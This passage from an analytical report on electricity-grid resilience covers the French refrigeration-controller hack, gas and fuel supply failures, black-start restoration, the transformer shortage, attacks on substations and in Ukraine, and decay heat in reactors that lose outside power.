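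The 50-megawatt threshold may exclude some relevant loads. The load points in the 2024 event averaged about 25 megawatts, though several may have belonged to one site.

More seriously, the first standards will not require data centres to ride through voltage dips. PJM expects NERC to add that requirement in 2027. Meanwhile, PJM has asked FERC to approve its own ride-through rules, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. Texas has had such rules since 1 August 2026.

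Compliance could be expensive. Savalia acknowledges that riding through a dip lets the disturbance reach further into a building, that some changes will take years, and that some existing equipment can't ride through dips. He still recommends removing the counting schemes, which should be cheaper than replacing hardware.

### The attack on French supermarket refrigerators

Attackers can also exploit small networked devices at many sites in one night. On the night of 11–12 October 2026, hackers took over supermarket refrigeration controllers across France and started long defrosting cycles. One manager in Normandy found his freezers at 40°C. The attack reached about 700 stores, according to The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail*, and prosecutors are investigating fires as well as spoiled food. Centrum.cz's *Hackeři zaútočili na supermarkety. Místo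 krádeže peněz zničili potraviny za miliony* reports that the head of one chain thought the damage could reach tens of millions of euros.

The controllers were connected to the internet so that contractors could monitor temperatures remotely. Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer, said that most of its affected devices were old models that no longer received security updates. Researchers had published weaknesses in a Danfoss system in August, but investigators have not confirmed that the hackers used them. Investigators have also examined equipment from other makers, so the attack may have exploited more than one flaw. By mid-October nobody had claimed responsibility, and no public report had confirmed that the attackers used AI.

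The attack caused no reported problem on the electricity grid. Even if each store had drawn an extra 100 kilowatts, the total would have been 70 megawatts, far too little to disturb France's supply. The harm was also fairly easy to reverse, since the Normandy store had its refrigeration working again the same day. But the attack does show that when a common type of device is poorly protected, attackers can skip much of the work of studying each site, which was an obstacle for the hackers in Poland.

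Removing remote access would also make old controllers like these harder to fix. Manufacturers would need to send technicians to hundreds of thousands of devices to fix a flaw, and many devices would probably never get the fix. It might be safer to let manufacturers install signed updates remotely and gradually, but prevent them from switching off many devices at once.

### How dispersed equipment can make a grid stronger

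In a grid with many small plants, one broken turbine or burnt-out transformer matters less, and an enemy with missiles or drones has to hit many more targets. Batteries can also respond to a falling frequency in a fraction of a second, faster than a conventional power plant. These advantages apply on most days, whereas a failure of a whole fleet would be rare.

Most home solar systems shut down when the grid does, partly to protect crews working on the wires, so dispersed equipment doesn't automatically provide power in a blackout. To supply a house or a district without the grid, a system needs a grid-forming inverter, which sets its own voltage and frequency instead of following the grid's. It usually needs a battery too, because solar output varies.

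Grid-forming inverters can also help restart a dead grid. In 2017 a utility in southern California used a 33-megawatt battery to start a gas turbine without outside power. Energising large transformers and motors is harder because they draw a surge of current that can exceed an inverter's limit. A battery that is nearly empty when the blackout begins is also little help. If all the grid-forming inverters in a region came from one supplier, an attacker who broke into the supplier's systems could cause a blackout and then prevent the inverters from helping to restore power.

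## Gas, oil and diesel supply

Many large grids rely heavily on plants that burn gas. These plants can fail together even if they have different owners, equipment and software, because they draw on the same wells and pipelines. Supplying gas also takes electricity, so a shortage of either can cause a shortage of the other.

### How gas and electricity shortages feed each other

A gas well brings up water and other liquids along with the gas. Pumps and controls at the well need electricity, and so do the processing plants that remove the liquids. Compressors then push the gas along pipelines. Most compressors burn gas from the pipeline, but some have electric motors.

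When gas runs short, power plants produce less and grid operators may have to shed load. If the customers they cut off include wells, processing plants or electric compressors, gas production falls further and more power plants lose their fuel.

Suppose every 100 megawatts of load shedding disables gas facilities that fuel 20 megawatts of generation. An initial loss of 100 megawatts then leads to another 20, then 4, and so on, for a total of 125. If every 100 megawatts shed disables 50 megawatts of generation, the total is 200. If it disables 100 or more, the losses keep growing until operators have nothing left to cut. Utilities can weaken the loop by keeping the power on at gas facilities while they cut off other customers.

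The loop can take effect within hours because most gas plants keep no fuel on site. The gas already in the pipeline lasts a short time, though some plants can run for a few days on stored oil. American coal plants often keep two or three months of coal, and a nuclear reactor usually runs for 18 to 24 months between refuellings. A hydropower reservoir may hold from a few hours' to more than a year's supply of water, but its owner can't buy more in a drought.

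### Texas, February 2021

FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) is the fullest official account of the loop in action. From the morning of 15 February, Texas was short an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation for more than two days, nearly half its record winter demand at the time.

Across Texas and its neighbours, freezing caused 44% of the failures and reductions in output, and fuel problems, mostly with gas, caused 31%. Mechanical and electrical faults, which also became more common as it got colder, caused 21%. Of the 1,045 generating units affected, 58% were gas units and 27% were wind farms.

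Many plants shut down because the thin, water-filled tubes that measure pressure froze and gave false readings. One of the four Texas reactors shut down this way, although it had plenty of fuel. In 81% of the failures from freezing, the temperature was still above the minimum the plant was supposed to withstand.

Gas production in Texas fell to 70% below its January average. Liquids froze in the wells, companies closed some wells in advance to protect them, and icy roads kept repair crews away. Load shedding then made the shortfall worse. Most of the gas facilities that investigators surveyed were not on the utilities' lists of critical customers, so some lost power. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had not expected this, because it orders load shedding but local utilities choose which circuits to cut.

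The loop probably wasn't the main cause of the gas shortage. FERC and NERC attribute a little over a fifth of the lost production to power failures, and storm damage to power lines caused some of those failures. Of the gas units with fuel problems, 60% had failed or reduced output before operators cut power to any customers. The cold started the shortage and load shedding made it worse, though the investigators could not say by how much.

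The worst moments came shortly before two in the morning on 15 February, as generators failed faster than operators could shed load.

| Time | Frequency (hertz) | Total load shedding ordered (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 01:20 | 59.944 | 1,000 |
| 01:45 | 59.820 | 2,000 |
| 01:50 | 59.496 | 5,000 |
| 01:54 | 59.304 | 5,000 |
| 01:55 | 59.306 | 8,500 |
| 02:02 | Above 60 | 10,500 |

When the Texas grid's frequency fell below 59.4 hertz, a nine-minute timer started on relays that protected about 17,000 megawatts of generation. If the timer had run out, those plants would have disconnected, and the whole grid might have lost power. The frequency stayed below the threshold for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. The problem was that the generators still running had too little spare output to replace those that failed, not that inertia was low. The grid had more than two and a half times the inertia that ERCOT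 considers critical.

Load shedding peaked at 20,000 megawatts that evening and lasted nearly three days. Utilities had planned to rotate the outages so that nobody would be without power for long. But they had to spare critical customers and reserve a quarter of demand for automatic load shedding, leaving too few circuits to rotate. They also cut some of the reserved circuits, which weakened their last defence against another fall in frequency. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, and at least 210 died.

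Grid operators in neighbouring states also lost many plants, but they could import nearly 13,000 megawatts, compared with little more than 1,000 for Texas. Because of those imports, together they cut only 3,418 megawatts of customer demand at their worst points.

### What later winters showed

A region that is short of power can import it only if its neighbours have some to spare. In December 2022, Winter Storm Elliott brought extreme cold to most of the eastern United States. According to FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023), 90,500 megawatts of generation failed at the same time. Including plants that were already out of service, 18% of the Eastern Interconnection's expected capacity was unavailable. Utilities in the Southeast cut off more than 5,400 megawatts of demand, the most in that interconnection's history.

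Many of the failures resembled those in Texas. NERC found that nearly 80% of the generating units that failed did so at temperatures above their documented minimum operating temperature. Gas production in the Utica shale, a large gas field in and around Ohio, fell by 54%.

NERC's president, Jim Robb, thought New York City was highly likely to have lost its gas supply if the weather had not warmed up on Christmas Day, according to World Energy. Repairs would have taken months, according to *FERC Demands Gas Reliability Legislation following “Unprecedented” Gas Outages*, by the American environmental group NRDC. When a city's gas pipes lose pressure, technicians usually have to close the valve at each building, clear air from the pipes and relight appliances one by one. Restoring gas can therefore take much longer than restoring electricity, even if nothing has broken.

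Texas passed a law in 2021 that required power plants and important gas facilities to prepare for winter, and regulators told gas companies to identify sites that should keep their power during load shedding. Since April 2023, NERC's standards have required power plants across the country to have winter plans, but these standards don't cover gas wells and pipelines. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that the inquiry into Winter Storm Elliott called for new laws or regulations to cover them.

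Texas had no systemwide outages during its next big test, a severe storm in January 2026, and ERCOT did not need to ask customers to save power, according to ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026). In its monthly report, ERCOT (2026) credited better winter protection and a new way of running its electricity market. A four-day federal emergency order, announced in the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Issues Emergency Order to Secure Texas Grid* (2026), also helped. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that Texas could withstand a repeat of 2021.

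FERC reported that gas production across the country fell only moderately that winter. Robb nevertheless said the system had come "close to the edge". Fuel was one reason. Power Magazine distinguishes between having enough plants to meet peak demand and having enough fuel to run them for several days. The eastern grid had enough plants, but its fuel supply showed strain. For several days in late January, all of New England's gas-fired generation relied on injections of liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled to a liquid so that ships can carry it.

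### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

Countries that import most of their gas by ship can lose that supply for much longer than a storm lasts. After war with the United States and Israel began at the end of February 2026, Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries around 20% of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas (LNG), according to the Middle East Institute's *MENA Energy Recap Q1 2026*. Asia buys about 83% of the LNG that passes through the strait, according to NUS Middle East Institute's *Energy at Risk*. Iranian strikes also damaged Qatar's export plant. Qatar's energy minister expected 17% of the country's capacity to be out of service for three to five years, according to Verkkouutiset's *Maailman kaasutoimitukset voivat romahtaa 10 päivässä*.

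Cargoes already at sea gave Asian buyers a few weeks to prepare. Business Standard's *Asia braces for LNG shock as Strait of Hormuz blockade chokes supply* cites the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, which found that South Korea could make up for all its missing gas until summer by burning more coal. Japan could replace up to 70% of its gas-fired generation the same way.

Pakistan was more exposed because it bought about 99% of its LNG from Qatar. LNG had supplied about a fifth of its electricity over the previous five years, but only 4–6% in March and April 2026 (CSIS's *Pakistan's LNG Imports Under Pressure*). About 4,700 megawatts of generating capacity stood idle for lack of LNG, according to Arab News' *Pakistan says 4,700 MW power hit by LNG shortage amid Iran war*.

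Pakistan's government estimated that the country needed LNG whenever demand rose above 16,500 megawatts, and that every further 500 megawatts meant an hour of power cuts. The News' *A war in the Persian Gulf is plunging Pakistan into darkness* reported demand of 18,000 megawatts, which by that estimate meant three hours of cuts. But The News' *Pakistan faces extensive blackouts as gas shortfall worsens* cited local reports of outages of up to 14 hours, mostly in rural areas.

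Other sources of power limited the damage. On 29 April, hydropower and domestic gas allowed Pakistan to avoid power cuts in the peak evening hours. Households and businesses had installed many solar panels since the gas price shock of 2022, which helped reduce the country's dependence on imported fossil fuels from 32% to 25% (The Express Tribune's *US-Iran war exposes cost of Asia's fossil fuel reliance* (2026)). Some of the other measures reduced later reliability. For example, Pakistan postponed maintenance at nuclear plants, according to Business Recorder's *Strait of Hormuz closure*.

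In Bangladesh, gas deliveries to power plants fell by only about 6%, but four of the five state-run urea fertiliser factories had to shut for at least fifteen days in the middle of a rice-growing season, according to Global Voices' *Bangladesh’s energy crisis worsens as US's war on Iran drags on* (2026). Counting only power cuts therefore understates the harm a gas shortage does.

The disruption has lasted for months. In mid-September, Qatari shipments through the strait were still "all but dried up", according to The Straits Times' *A $9.4 billion fuel bill sees developing Asian nations sour on LNG* (2026). Open Magazine's *Strait of Hormuz crisis* described continuing disruption in November.

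How fast a fuel shortage develops seems to matter more to the grid's stability than how long it lasts. Pakistan lost most of its LNG for weeks and had scheduled power cuts, while Texas came within five minutes of a possible total blackout after one night of failures. If fuel runs down over weeks, operators can plan which customers to cut off and keep supply and demand in balance. People still suffer from the cuts, but the grid keeps running, so it doesn't need a restart.

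### Why Colonial Pipeline stopped its own pipeline

Fuel can also stop flowing when nothing is broken and there is no shortage. Colonial Pipeline's network runs for 5,500 miles and carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. On 7 May 2021, staff found a ransom note on one of its computers. A criminal group called DarkSide had entered through an old remote-access account that required only a password, and had encrypted business systems. The company shut down the whole pipeline within about an hour, although nobody found evidence that the group had reached the computers that controlled it. The company began restarting the pipeline on 12 May, after paying a ransom of about $4.4 million.

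Joseph Blount, the chief executive, told Congress that the company had wanted to stop the malware from spreading to the pipeline's controls. Some press reports said the company also worried that it couldn't bill its customers. Thousands of filling stations ran out of petrol, partly because drivers rushed to fill their tanks. Some stations ran dry even in Florida, which gets most of its fuel by ship.

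The shutdown may have been reasonable given what the company knew. If it had seen a 5% chance that intruders could cause a spill costing $2 billion, the expected loss would have been $100 million, probably far more than a few days' lost revenue. But drivers and other businesses bear most of the losses from a fuel shortage, so a company that considers only its own losses may shut down too readily.

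Attackers can therefore cause a shortage without reaching any operational technology, as long as the owner can't rule out that they have. A company has less reason to shut down as a precaution if it has tested the separation between its office and control networks and has practised running without the office systems.

### Why diesel sets the limit in a long blackout

Most large backup generators burn diesel. The amounts of fuel on site vary widely, but these ranges are typical in the United States:

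| Site | Usual backup |
|---|---|
| Mobile phone mast | 4–8 hours of battery; some also have a generator |
| Telephone exchange | Several hours of battery, then 1–3 days of diesel |
| Data centre | 1–2 days of diesel |
| Hospital | 1–4 days of diesel |
| Water works | From nothing to about 3 days of diesel |
| Nuclear plant | About 7 days of diesel for emergency generators |

A diesel generator burns roughly 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour, so a hospital that needs 1 megawatt uses about 6,500 litres a day. A 20,000-litre tank lasts three days. A large tanker lorry carries about 34,000 litres, enough to supply five such hospitals for one day.

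A wide blackout wouldn't quickly exhaust the national diesel supply. Generators producing 10,000 megawatts would burn about 65 million litres a day, roughly a tenth of the diesel and heating oil the United States normally uses. Delivering the fuel would be harder, because it would fill about 1,900 lorries a day.

Each fuel delivery depends on other services. Depots need electricity to pump diesel into the lorries, and drivers need passable roads and fuel. Customers need telephones to place orders, and suppliers may want payment through banking systems that are down. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, many filling stations around New York had fuel but no power to pump it. Florida requires some stations to have wiring for a portable generator, which is a cheap remedy if enough generators are available.

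Many sites also depend on the same few suppliers. A company that has promised emergency deliveries to forty hospitals and waterworks can probably keep that promise if two lose power, but perhaps not if all forty do. Refineries are vulnerable too. After the Texas freeze, production in the state's refining and petrochemical sector was 50% lower in February than in January, according to a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas analysis that FERC and NERC cite.

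Generators wear out even when they have enough fuel. If a generator breaks down on average once every 1,700 hours, it has about an 18% chance of failing within two weeks of continuous running and a 26% chance within three. Most backup generators run for only a few hours a year, so their owners may not keep the spare filters, oil and parts that weeks of continuous use require. Officials can send fuel and mechanics to the most important sites first, but they need working communications to know which sites are about to run out of fuel.

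## Restarting a grid after a total blackout and replacing destroyed equipment

Hospitals and waterworks have to rely on diesel until the grid returns. If neighbouring grids still have power, operators can restore power to the blacked-out area from its edges, which is largely how Spain recovered within a day. Otherwise they have to restart the grid from inside, which engineers call a black start. Restarting an intact grid would probably take days, or weeks if it went badly. Replacing destroyed equipment can take years, though a damaged grid can often supply some of its customers in the meantime.

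### From one plant to a whole grid

Most large power plants can't start without outside electricity to run their pumps, fans and controls. A black start therefore begins with a plant that can start alone, often a hydropower station or a small diesel generator. As Stockton describes it, operators send that plant's output along an isolated corridor of lines, called a cranking path, to start larger plants.

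The cranking path can itself cause trouble, because voltage rises along a line with no customers at the far end. If we ignore losses,

V2 = V1 / cos(360° × L / λ)

where V1 and V2 are the voltages at the near and far ends, L is the length of the line and λ is the wavelength of the alternating current, about 6,000 kilometres at 50 hertz. The voltage rises by 5% along an empty line of 300 kilometres and by 15% along one of 500. Operators choose short paths, lower the plant's voltage and connect shunt reactors to keep the rise small. If they energise too much line at once, the plant may reach the limit of the reactive power it can absorb and disconnect, and they have to begin again.

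Operators then connect customers in small blocks, which steadies the voltage and gives the generators a load. Each block makes the frequency dip. In a newly started area with 500 megawatts of generators and an inertia constant of 4 seconds, a 20-megawatt block makes the frequency fall at 0.25 hertz per second, sixty times as fast as the same block would in a 30-gigawatt grid.

The size of each block is also hard to predict. After hours without power, refrigerators and electric heaters that normally run at different times all switch on together, while factories may stay closed. Rooftop solar panels may or may not be producing. Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) considers demand after a national blackout an under-researched problem and has started a project to estimate it.

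Each restarted plant and its customers form an electrical island with its own frequency. To join two islands, operators must match their frequencies and voltages, then close the breaker between them when the two are in step. If one island runs at 50 hertz and the other at 50.1, they drift in and out of step every ten seconds. Closing the breaker at the wrong moment can damage generators or black out both islands. Spanish operators repeatedly failed to join key islands during the 2025 recovery, according to Stockton.

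### What can stop a restart

A plant that can start without outside power still needs fuel. The cold that nearly caused a total blackout in Texas in 2021 also disabled some of the plants that were supposed to restart its grid. Substations need batteries to run their relays and breakers until power returns, and if the batteries run down first, crews have to bring a generator to each site. Mobile phones and landlines may stop working soon after a national blackout, so grid companies need their own telephone links to coordinate the restart.

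American utilities have restarted grids in Puerto Rico and Hawaii but, according to Stockton, never on the mainland. They have plenty of experience repairing grids after hurricanes, but in those cases power is available from outside the damaged area. NERC's standards require plans, training and exercises for black start. The Department of Energy runs Liberty Eclipse, an exercise programme in which utilities practise restoring power while under attack.

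Batteries with grid-forming inverters could give operators many more places from which to restart the grid. Stockton thinks any benefit is years away, because American utilities are installing fewer of these batteries than forecasters expected and nobody has settled how operators would balance supply and demand as the restarted islands of the grid grow.

### Britain's five-day target

The UK government legally requires Britain's electricity system operator to be able to restore 60% of demand in each region within 24 hours of a total blackout, and all demand within five days. NESO's *Electricity System Restoration Standard* gives 31 December 2026 as the deadline for having this capability.

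NESO's *Electricity System Restoration Assurance Framework 2026/27*, a consultation draft, explains how NESO expects to meet the target. It assumes that the first block of customers has power within 2.5 hours of a blackout being confirmed, that another block follows every ten minutes on average, and that twelve local restart plans can run at once. Twelve plans running at that pace would connect about 1,550 blocks in the rest of the first day. If national demand were 40,000 megawatts, blocks would have to average about 15 megawatts to restore 60% of it. That looks feasible, since blocks can get larger as more generators join.

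The estimated restoration time is sensitive to how often blocks fail to connect. NESO assumes that 5% of blocks fail to connect properly, though the risk falls as a generator takes on more load. If the risk stayed at 5%, the chance of connecting twenty blocks in a row without a failure would be only 36%. At 1%, it would be 82%. In NESO's model, cutting the failure rate to 1% would shorten the time to restore 60% of demand by 24%, and connecting blocks every ten minutes everywhere would shorten it by about a third.

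All the local distribution companies have told NESO they are confident they can meet the ten-minute pace, but no formal rule required it when NESO wrote the draft. NESO has since said that a related change to the grid rules will not reach the regulator, Ofgem, until late spring 2027, and that having it in force by the deadline is "not critical".

Power plants also have to withstand the wait for outside power to return. By 2025, the owners of 60 of the 72 gigawatts of generation covered by NESO's agreements had confirmed that their plants would be able to last 72 hours without it by the deadline. NESO says this is enough to meet the target. But full restoration may take five days, so the last plants to get outside power back could need more fuel or fresh batteries before then.

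NESO has tested individual plants, including one that energised a large transformer, but the national estimate comes from a model. The risk to its plan that NESO scores highest is that the model's assumptions no longer match reality. Its list of risks does not include destroyed transformers or an attacker who interferes with the restart. Five days is therefore a reasonable planning figure for an accident but probably too optimistic for a war.

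Stockton's estimate of many weeks for the large American interconnections is much longer, partly because they are so much bigger.

### Why large power transformers take years to replace

Crews can often repair a fallen line or a damaged breaker within days. Large power transformers take much longer to replace, because manufacturers build them to order. *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain* (Pereira, 2026), a presentation by a US Department of Energy official, reports that manufacturers make an average of about 1.3 units of each design. A transformer from another substation may have the wrong voltages or be too big for the site. The largest weigh about 400 tons, so moving one can require special railway wagons, reinforced bridges and weeks of planning.

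The International Energy Agency surveyed leading companies in the industry for *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025) and found that waits for large power transformers were as long as four years, and that average waits had almost doubled since 2021. In the United States, the average wait in the second quarter of 2025 was 128 weeks, or 144 weeks for the units that connect power plants to the grid, according to EEPower's *Transformer supply chain woes persist as energy demand grows*. In May 2026, pv magazine reported that analysts at the consultancy PwC still put the wait for high-capacity units at up to four years. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives lower estimates of over 12 months for most units and over 24 months for the largest.

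As recently as 2020, buyers waited only months for a transformer, according to *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a report by NIAC, a council that advises the US president on infrastructure. Since then, demand has grown faster than manufacturing capacity. American demand for substation transformers rose by 116% between 2019 and 2025, partly because of new power plants and data centres.

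Manufacturers are expanding, but the specialised machines for a new production line can take two to four years to arrive, a Hitachi Energy executive said in pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* (2026). Manufacturers also need enough of the special steel for transformer cores, and engineers who can design one-off units. Rystad still expects a large amount of new factory capacity to open in 2026, led by the United States, so waits may start to fall.

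A blackout could be shorter than the four-year wait for a new transformer. Most of that wait is spent in a queue behind other customers, and a government could move its orders to the front in an emergency. Operators can also route power around a damaged substation, run the surviving transformers harder or take units from less important sites.

These remedies work less well as the losses grow. In EPRI's worst case for a single nuclear pulse, 49 transformers are at risk. If manufacturers could supply a damaged country with 200 suitable transformers a year, replacing those 49 would use about three months of that supply. Replacing 600 would take three years, and many areas might have rationed power until then.

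### Spares and reserves

*Electricity Grid* (2023), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor, found that many American utilities can't easily afford to keep spare transformers. GAO reported that a large transformer can cost $10 million, plus hundreds of thousands of dollars to move. A spare may also sit unused for decades and fit only a few sites.

Utilities can share the cost of spare transformers through the Spare Transformer Equipment Program or a company called Grid Assurance, which both give members access to spares in an emergency. The Climate Leadership Council's *The Next Project Vault Should Protect America's Power Grid*, an opinion piece that argues for a national reserve, says that these schemes mainly serve large utilities and leave out most cooperatives and city-owned utilities. When the American Public Power Association, which represents city-owned utilities, surveyed its members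 in March and April 2026, large power transformers were among the items they most often reported as scarce.

Officials and companies told GAO that the lack of standard designs would make it hard to choose what to store in a federal stockpile, and that government purchases could lengthen the wait for other buyers. The infrastructure council proposed a "strategic virtual reserve" instead. According to Utility Dive, the government would promise to buy transformers if orders slowed, which would give manufacturers the confidence to expand. This could shorten waits in the long run, but a stockpile of a few adaptable designs would be more useful in the first weeks after an attack because the transformers would already be built.

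In 2023, GAO recommended that the Department of Energy make plans, with dates, to relieve the shortage and to bring more utilities into the sharing schemes. Both recommendations were still open in May 2026. The department was working on common specifications and a website to help utilities find compatible equipment, but had set no date for the website or a plan. It is also supporting research into flexible transformers that would fit many sites.

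President Trump called American capacity to make grid equipment "dangerously limited" in the White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026), which he signed in April. It allows the government to buy equipment and finance factories. Jean Su of the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, told Utility Dive that only about $323 million remained in the relevant fund for the year. The Department of Energy also plans a programme of up to $375 million to expand manufacturing. That sum would buy fewer than 40 of the most expensive transformers, so the programme can help only if it attracts much more private investment.

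### Attacks on substations and cables

Attackers have damaged parts of the American and German grids without causing a large blackout. In April 2013 an attack on a substation in California damaged 17 transformers, and repairs took almost a month. Hardly anyone lost power, because operators rerouted it and asked nearby plants to produce more.

An attack on two substations in North Carolina in December 2022 did less physical damage but caused a much longer outage. About 45,000 customers lost power, some for four days, because the area had few other routes for electricity. The state's medical examiner later ruled one woman's death a homicide. Even if each customer represented 2.5 people and everyone lost power for four days, the total would have been about 11 million person-hours, a fifth of the total for Quebec's 1989 blackout.

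An attack on power cables in Berlin on 3 January 2026 cut off power to about 45,000 households and more than 2,000 businesses in freezing weather. The last of them got power back on 7 January.

In these cases, whether power could be rerouted mattered more than how much equipment was broken. All three attacks were local, so repair crews, spare parts and a working grid were close by. An attacker who hit many substations at once could remove the alternative routes and leave utilities competing for the same crews and spares. Pereira notes that large transformers are often in isolated, unprotected places.

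### Ukraine since October 2022

Russia has attacked Ukraine's grid with missiles and drones since October 2022, in the longest and hardest test a modern power system has faced. Before the full-scale invasion, Ukraine had about 38 gigawatts of generation that operators could call on when needed, according to the IEA. It soon lost a large share of it, including Europe's biggest nuclear plant, to occupation and bombardment.

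Ukraine's grid came closest to total collapse on 23 November 2022, when strikes cut power to most of the country and disconnected every nuclear plant. Operators reconnected all of the plants within two days. This recovery is evidence that crews can restore a broken grid during a war, and it is stronger evidence than any exercise. Ukraine did, however, have help from the European grid, which it had joined in March 2022.

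Russia's attacks became heavier again in the autumn of 2025. The Ministry of Energy of Ukraine (2026) reported on 5 March that the attacks had damaged more than 9 gigawatts of thermal and hydropower capacity since October, and that crews had partly restored 3.5 gigawatts. The head of the energy company DTEK told Bloomberg that some regions were without electricity for 15 to 20 hours a day that winter, according to Novyny.LIVE's *Up to 20 hours per day of power outages*.

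Several sources of supply kept the rest of the grid working. In its most optimistic scenario for that winter, which assumed no new attacks, DiXi Group, a Ukrainian think tank, expected nine nuclear reactors to supply 7.7 gigawatts. Repaired thermal plants and new small gas generators would add 3.8 gigawatts, and hydropower and renewables up to 1.5 at the evening peak. The total of 13 gigawatts is about a third of what Ukraine had available before 2022. Demand had also fallen, because millions of people had left and many factories had closed. The small gas generators have a combined capacity of 1.5 gigawatts, and because that capacity is spread across many sites, Russia has to hit more targets to achieve the same effect.

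Crews repaired plants between attacks. About 1.4 gigawatts returned to service between December 2025 and January 2026, according to Green Deal Ukraina, a research project on Ukrainian energy. Foreign governments and companies sent equipment, some of it from closed power plants.

Ukraine's electricity imports rose from 415,000 megawatt-hours in November 2025 to 1.26 million in February 2026, according to *Racing against the next winter* (2026) by the Polish research institute OSW. The February figure averages out to about 1,900 megawatts. Ukraine could have imported more in the early winter. DiXi Group's *In December Ukraine imported the largest amount of electricity* reports that buyers used only 37% of the available import capacity in December. Ukraine had capped prices too low to attract enough foreign power. After it raised the caps on 17 January, average imports more than doubled, from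 775 to over 1,700 megawatts, according to Green Deal Ukraina's *Lessons from last winter*. Damaged lines and the need to keep some generators running inside Ukraine to steady the voltage may also have limited imports.

Planned outages accounted for the rest, as operators cut off groups of customers in turn. If 30 million people lost power for an average of eight hours a day over a hundred days, the total would be 24 billion person-hours. That is more than the 15 billion for the same number of people in a three-week blackout, but rotating outages are much easier to survive because people can charge batteries, pump water and heat their homes when the power is on.

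OSW concluded that Russia had considerably weakened Ukraine's power system but failed to paralyse it. The worst damage was to plants that supply both electricity and heat, which needed repair before the next winter. Ukraine hadn't finished repairing them by November 2026. UA.News' *On November 23, some regions will experience round-the-clock power outages* (2026) reported emergency cuts in five regions and repeated strikes on facilities that supply the Odesa region. Two days later the grid operator, Ukrenergo, said some regions were without power for up to 16 hours a day, according to LB.ua's *Перші морози та посилені російські атаки. Чи витримає енергетика України нові випробування* (2026).

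Ukraine's electricity exports meanwhile rose by 40% in the first full week of November, to 61,400 megawatt-hours, according to UA.News' *The power outage schedules for November 15 will be in effect* (2026). A country can have spare power at some hours or in some places and still be unable to deliver it where people need it. Ukrenergo blamed the power cuts on damage to networks as well as power plants.

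Outsiders can't check much of this. *Electricity and gas supply in Ukraine* (Carr, Meissner and Mikhnych, 2025) relies largely on news reports and social media because the government restricts official data, and it says the condition of transformers and generators is unclear. The damage totals may also count a plant more than once if Russia hit it again after repairs.

### Would another country hold out as well?

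Ukraine has shown that a large grid can lose much of its generation and still supply most people with electricity for part of the day. This is strong evidence that heavy physical damage doesn't automatically lead to a permanent national blackout. Russia has had four years, a large arsenal and detailed knowledge of the Soviet-built grid, and it hasn't caused one.

A sudden attack on an unprepared country could have worse effects than Russia's attacks on Ukraine, which came in waves that left time for repairs. If all 9 gigawatts had disconnected in one night, the loss would have been three times what even the much larger continental European grid is designed to survive, and Ukraine's grid would probably have collapsed. Crews would then have had to carry out a black start with damaged plants and substations, perhaps under further attack.

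Ukraine also had advantages that another country might lack. Its neighbours could sell it power and give it equipment, which they could not have done if the same attack had hit them. Its crews had learned from earlier winters, and it had built concrete shelters around some transformers. Air defences stopped many of the missiles and drones. Russia may also have avoided destroying the reactors that supplied most of Ukraine's remaining electricity because it feared radiation or the international response.

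But an attacker would also find it hard to do in one night what Russia has failed to do in four years. The attacker would have to hit far more sites at once, and no cyberattack alone has ever destroyed large transformers. A country with many power plants and several routes between them could probably restore partial service even after severe damage, if it could restart the grid.

The IEA's *This coming winter, Ukraine’s energy security is once again at risk* recommends stronger physical defences, faster supplies of repair equipment, more dispersed generation and better use of connections with Europe. Ukraine has had to do much of this during the war. A country that ordered spare transformers only after the first attack might wait two to four years for them.

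## Nuclear power plants that lose outside power

When operators restart a grid after a blackout, they try to restore power to nuclear plants early, because a reactor needs electricity for cooling long after it has stopped producing any. If the grid stays down, the plant depends on a series of backups that last for hours, days or weeks. A large radioactive release becomes likely only if all of them fail or run out.

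### Why a reactor stays hot after it shuts down

When a plant loses its connection to the grid, control rods normally drop into the reactor and stop the chain reaction within seconds. But splitting uranium atoms leaves unstable fragments, which go on releasing energy as they break down. Engineers call this decay heat. A common approximation is

P / P0 = 0.066 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

where P/P0 is decay heat as a share of full power, t is the number of seconds since shutdown and T is the number of seconds the reactor had been running. The formula gives values that are somewhat too low for the first hour. Typical values for a reactor that has run for about a year are:

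| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Heat from a 3,000 MW reactor |
|---|---|---|
| One minute | About 3.5% | 105 MW |
| One hour | About 1.3% | 40 MW |
| One day | About 0.5% | 15 MW |
| One month | About 0.15% | 4.5 MW |

The 3,000 megawatts are thermal power, enough to generate about 1,000 megawatts of electricity. A day after shutdown, the reactor still gives off 15 megawatts of heat, or 1.3 million megajoules a day. Heating a kilogram of cold water and turning it into steam takes about 2.6 megajoules, so the reactor would boil off about 500 tonnes of water a day. That is about 6 litres a second, and a fire engine can pump several times as much. The hard part is getting the water into a sealed system at high pressure, through valves that may also need power.

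### From a lost power line to damaged fuel

Emergency diesel generators start automatically and usually take over within about ten seconds. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American plants, recommends keeping at least seven days of fuel on site. Most sites can store more, according to the NRC's *Long-Term Cooling and Unattended Water Makeup of Spent Fuel Pools* (2025).

If the diesels fail too, the plant is in a station blackout. Batteries can run instruments and small valves, but not the large cooling pumps, so most reactors also have a pump that runs on steam from the reactor's decay heat. It needs little electricity, but operators can lose control of it once the batteries are flat. Meanwhile, staff can connect portable pumps and generators.

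| Stage | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Emergency diesels | About 7 days on stored fuel, longer with deliveries |
| Batteries | 4–8 hours, longer if staff switch off less important equipment |
| Steam-driven pump | Several hours to about 3 days |
| Portable equipment | Several hours to connect, then as long as fuel and water last |
| No cooling | Fuel damage begins after about 1–3 hours if cooling stops right after shutdown, later if it stops days afterwards |

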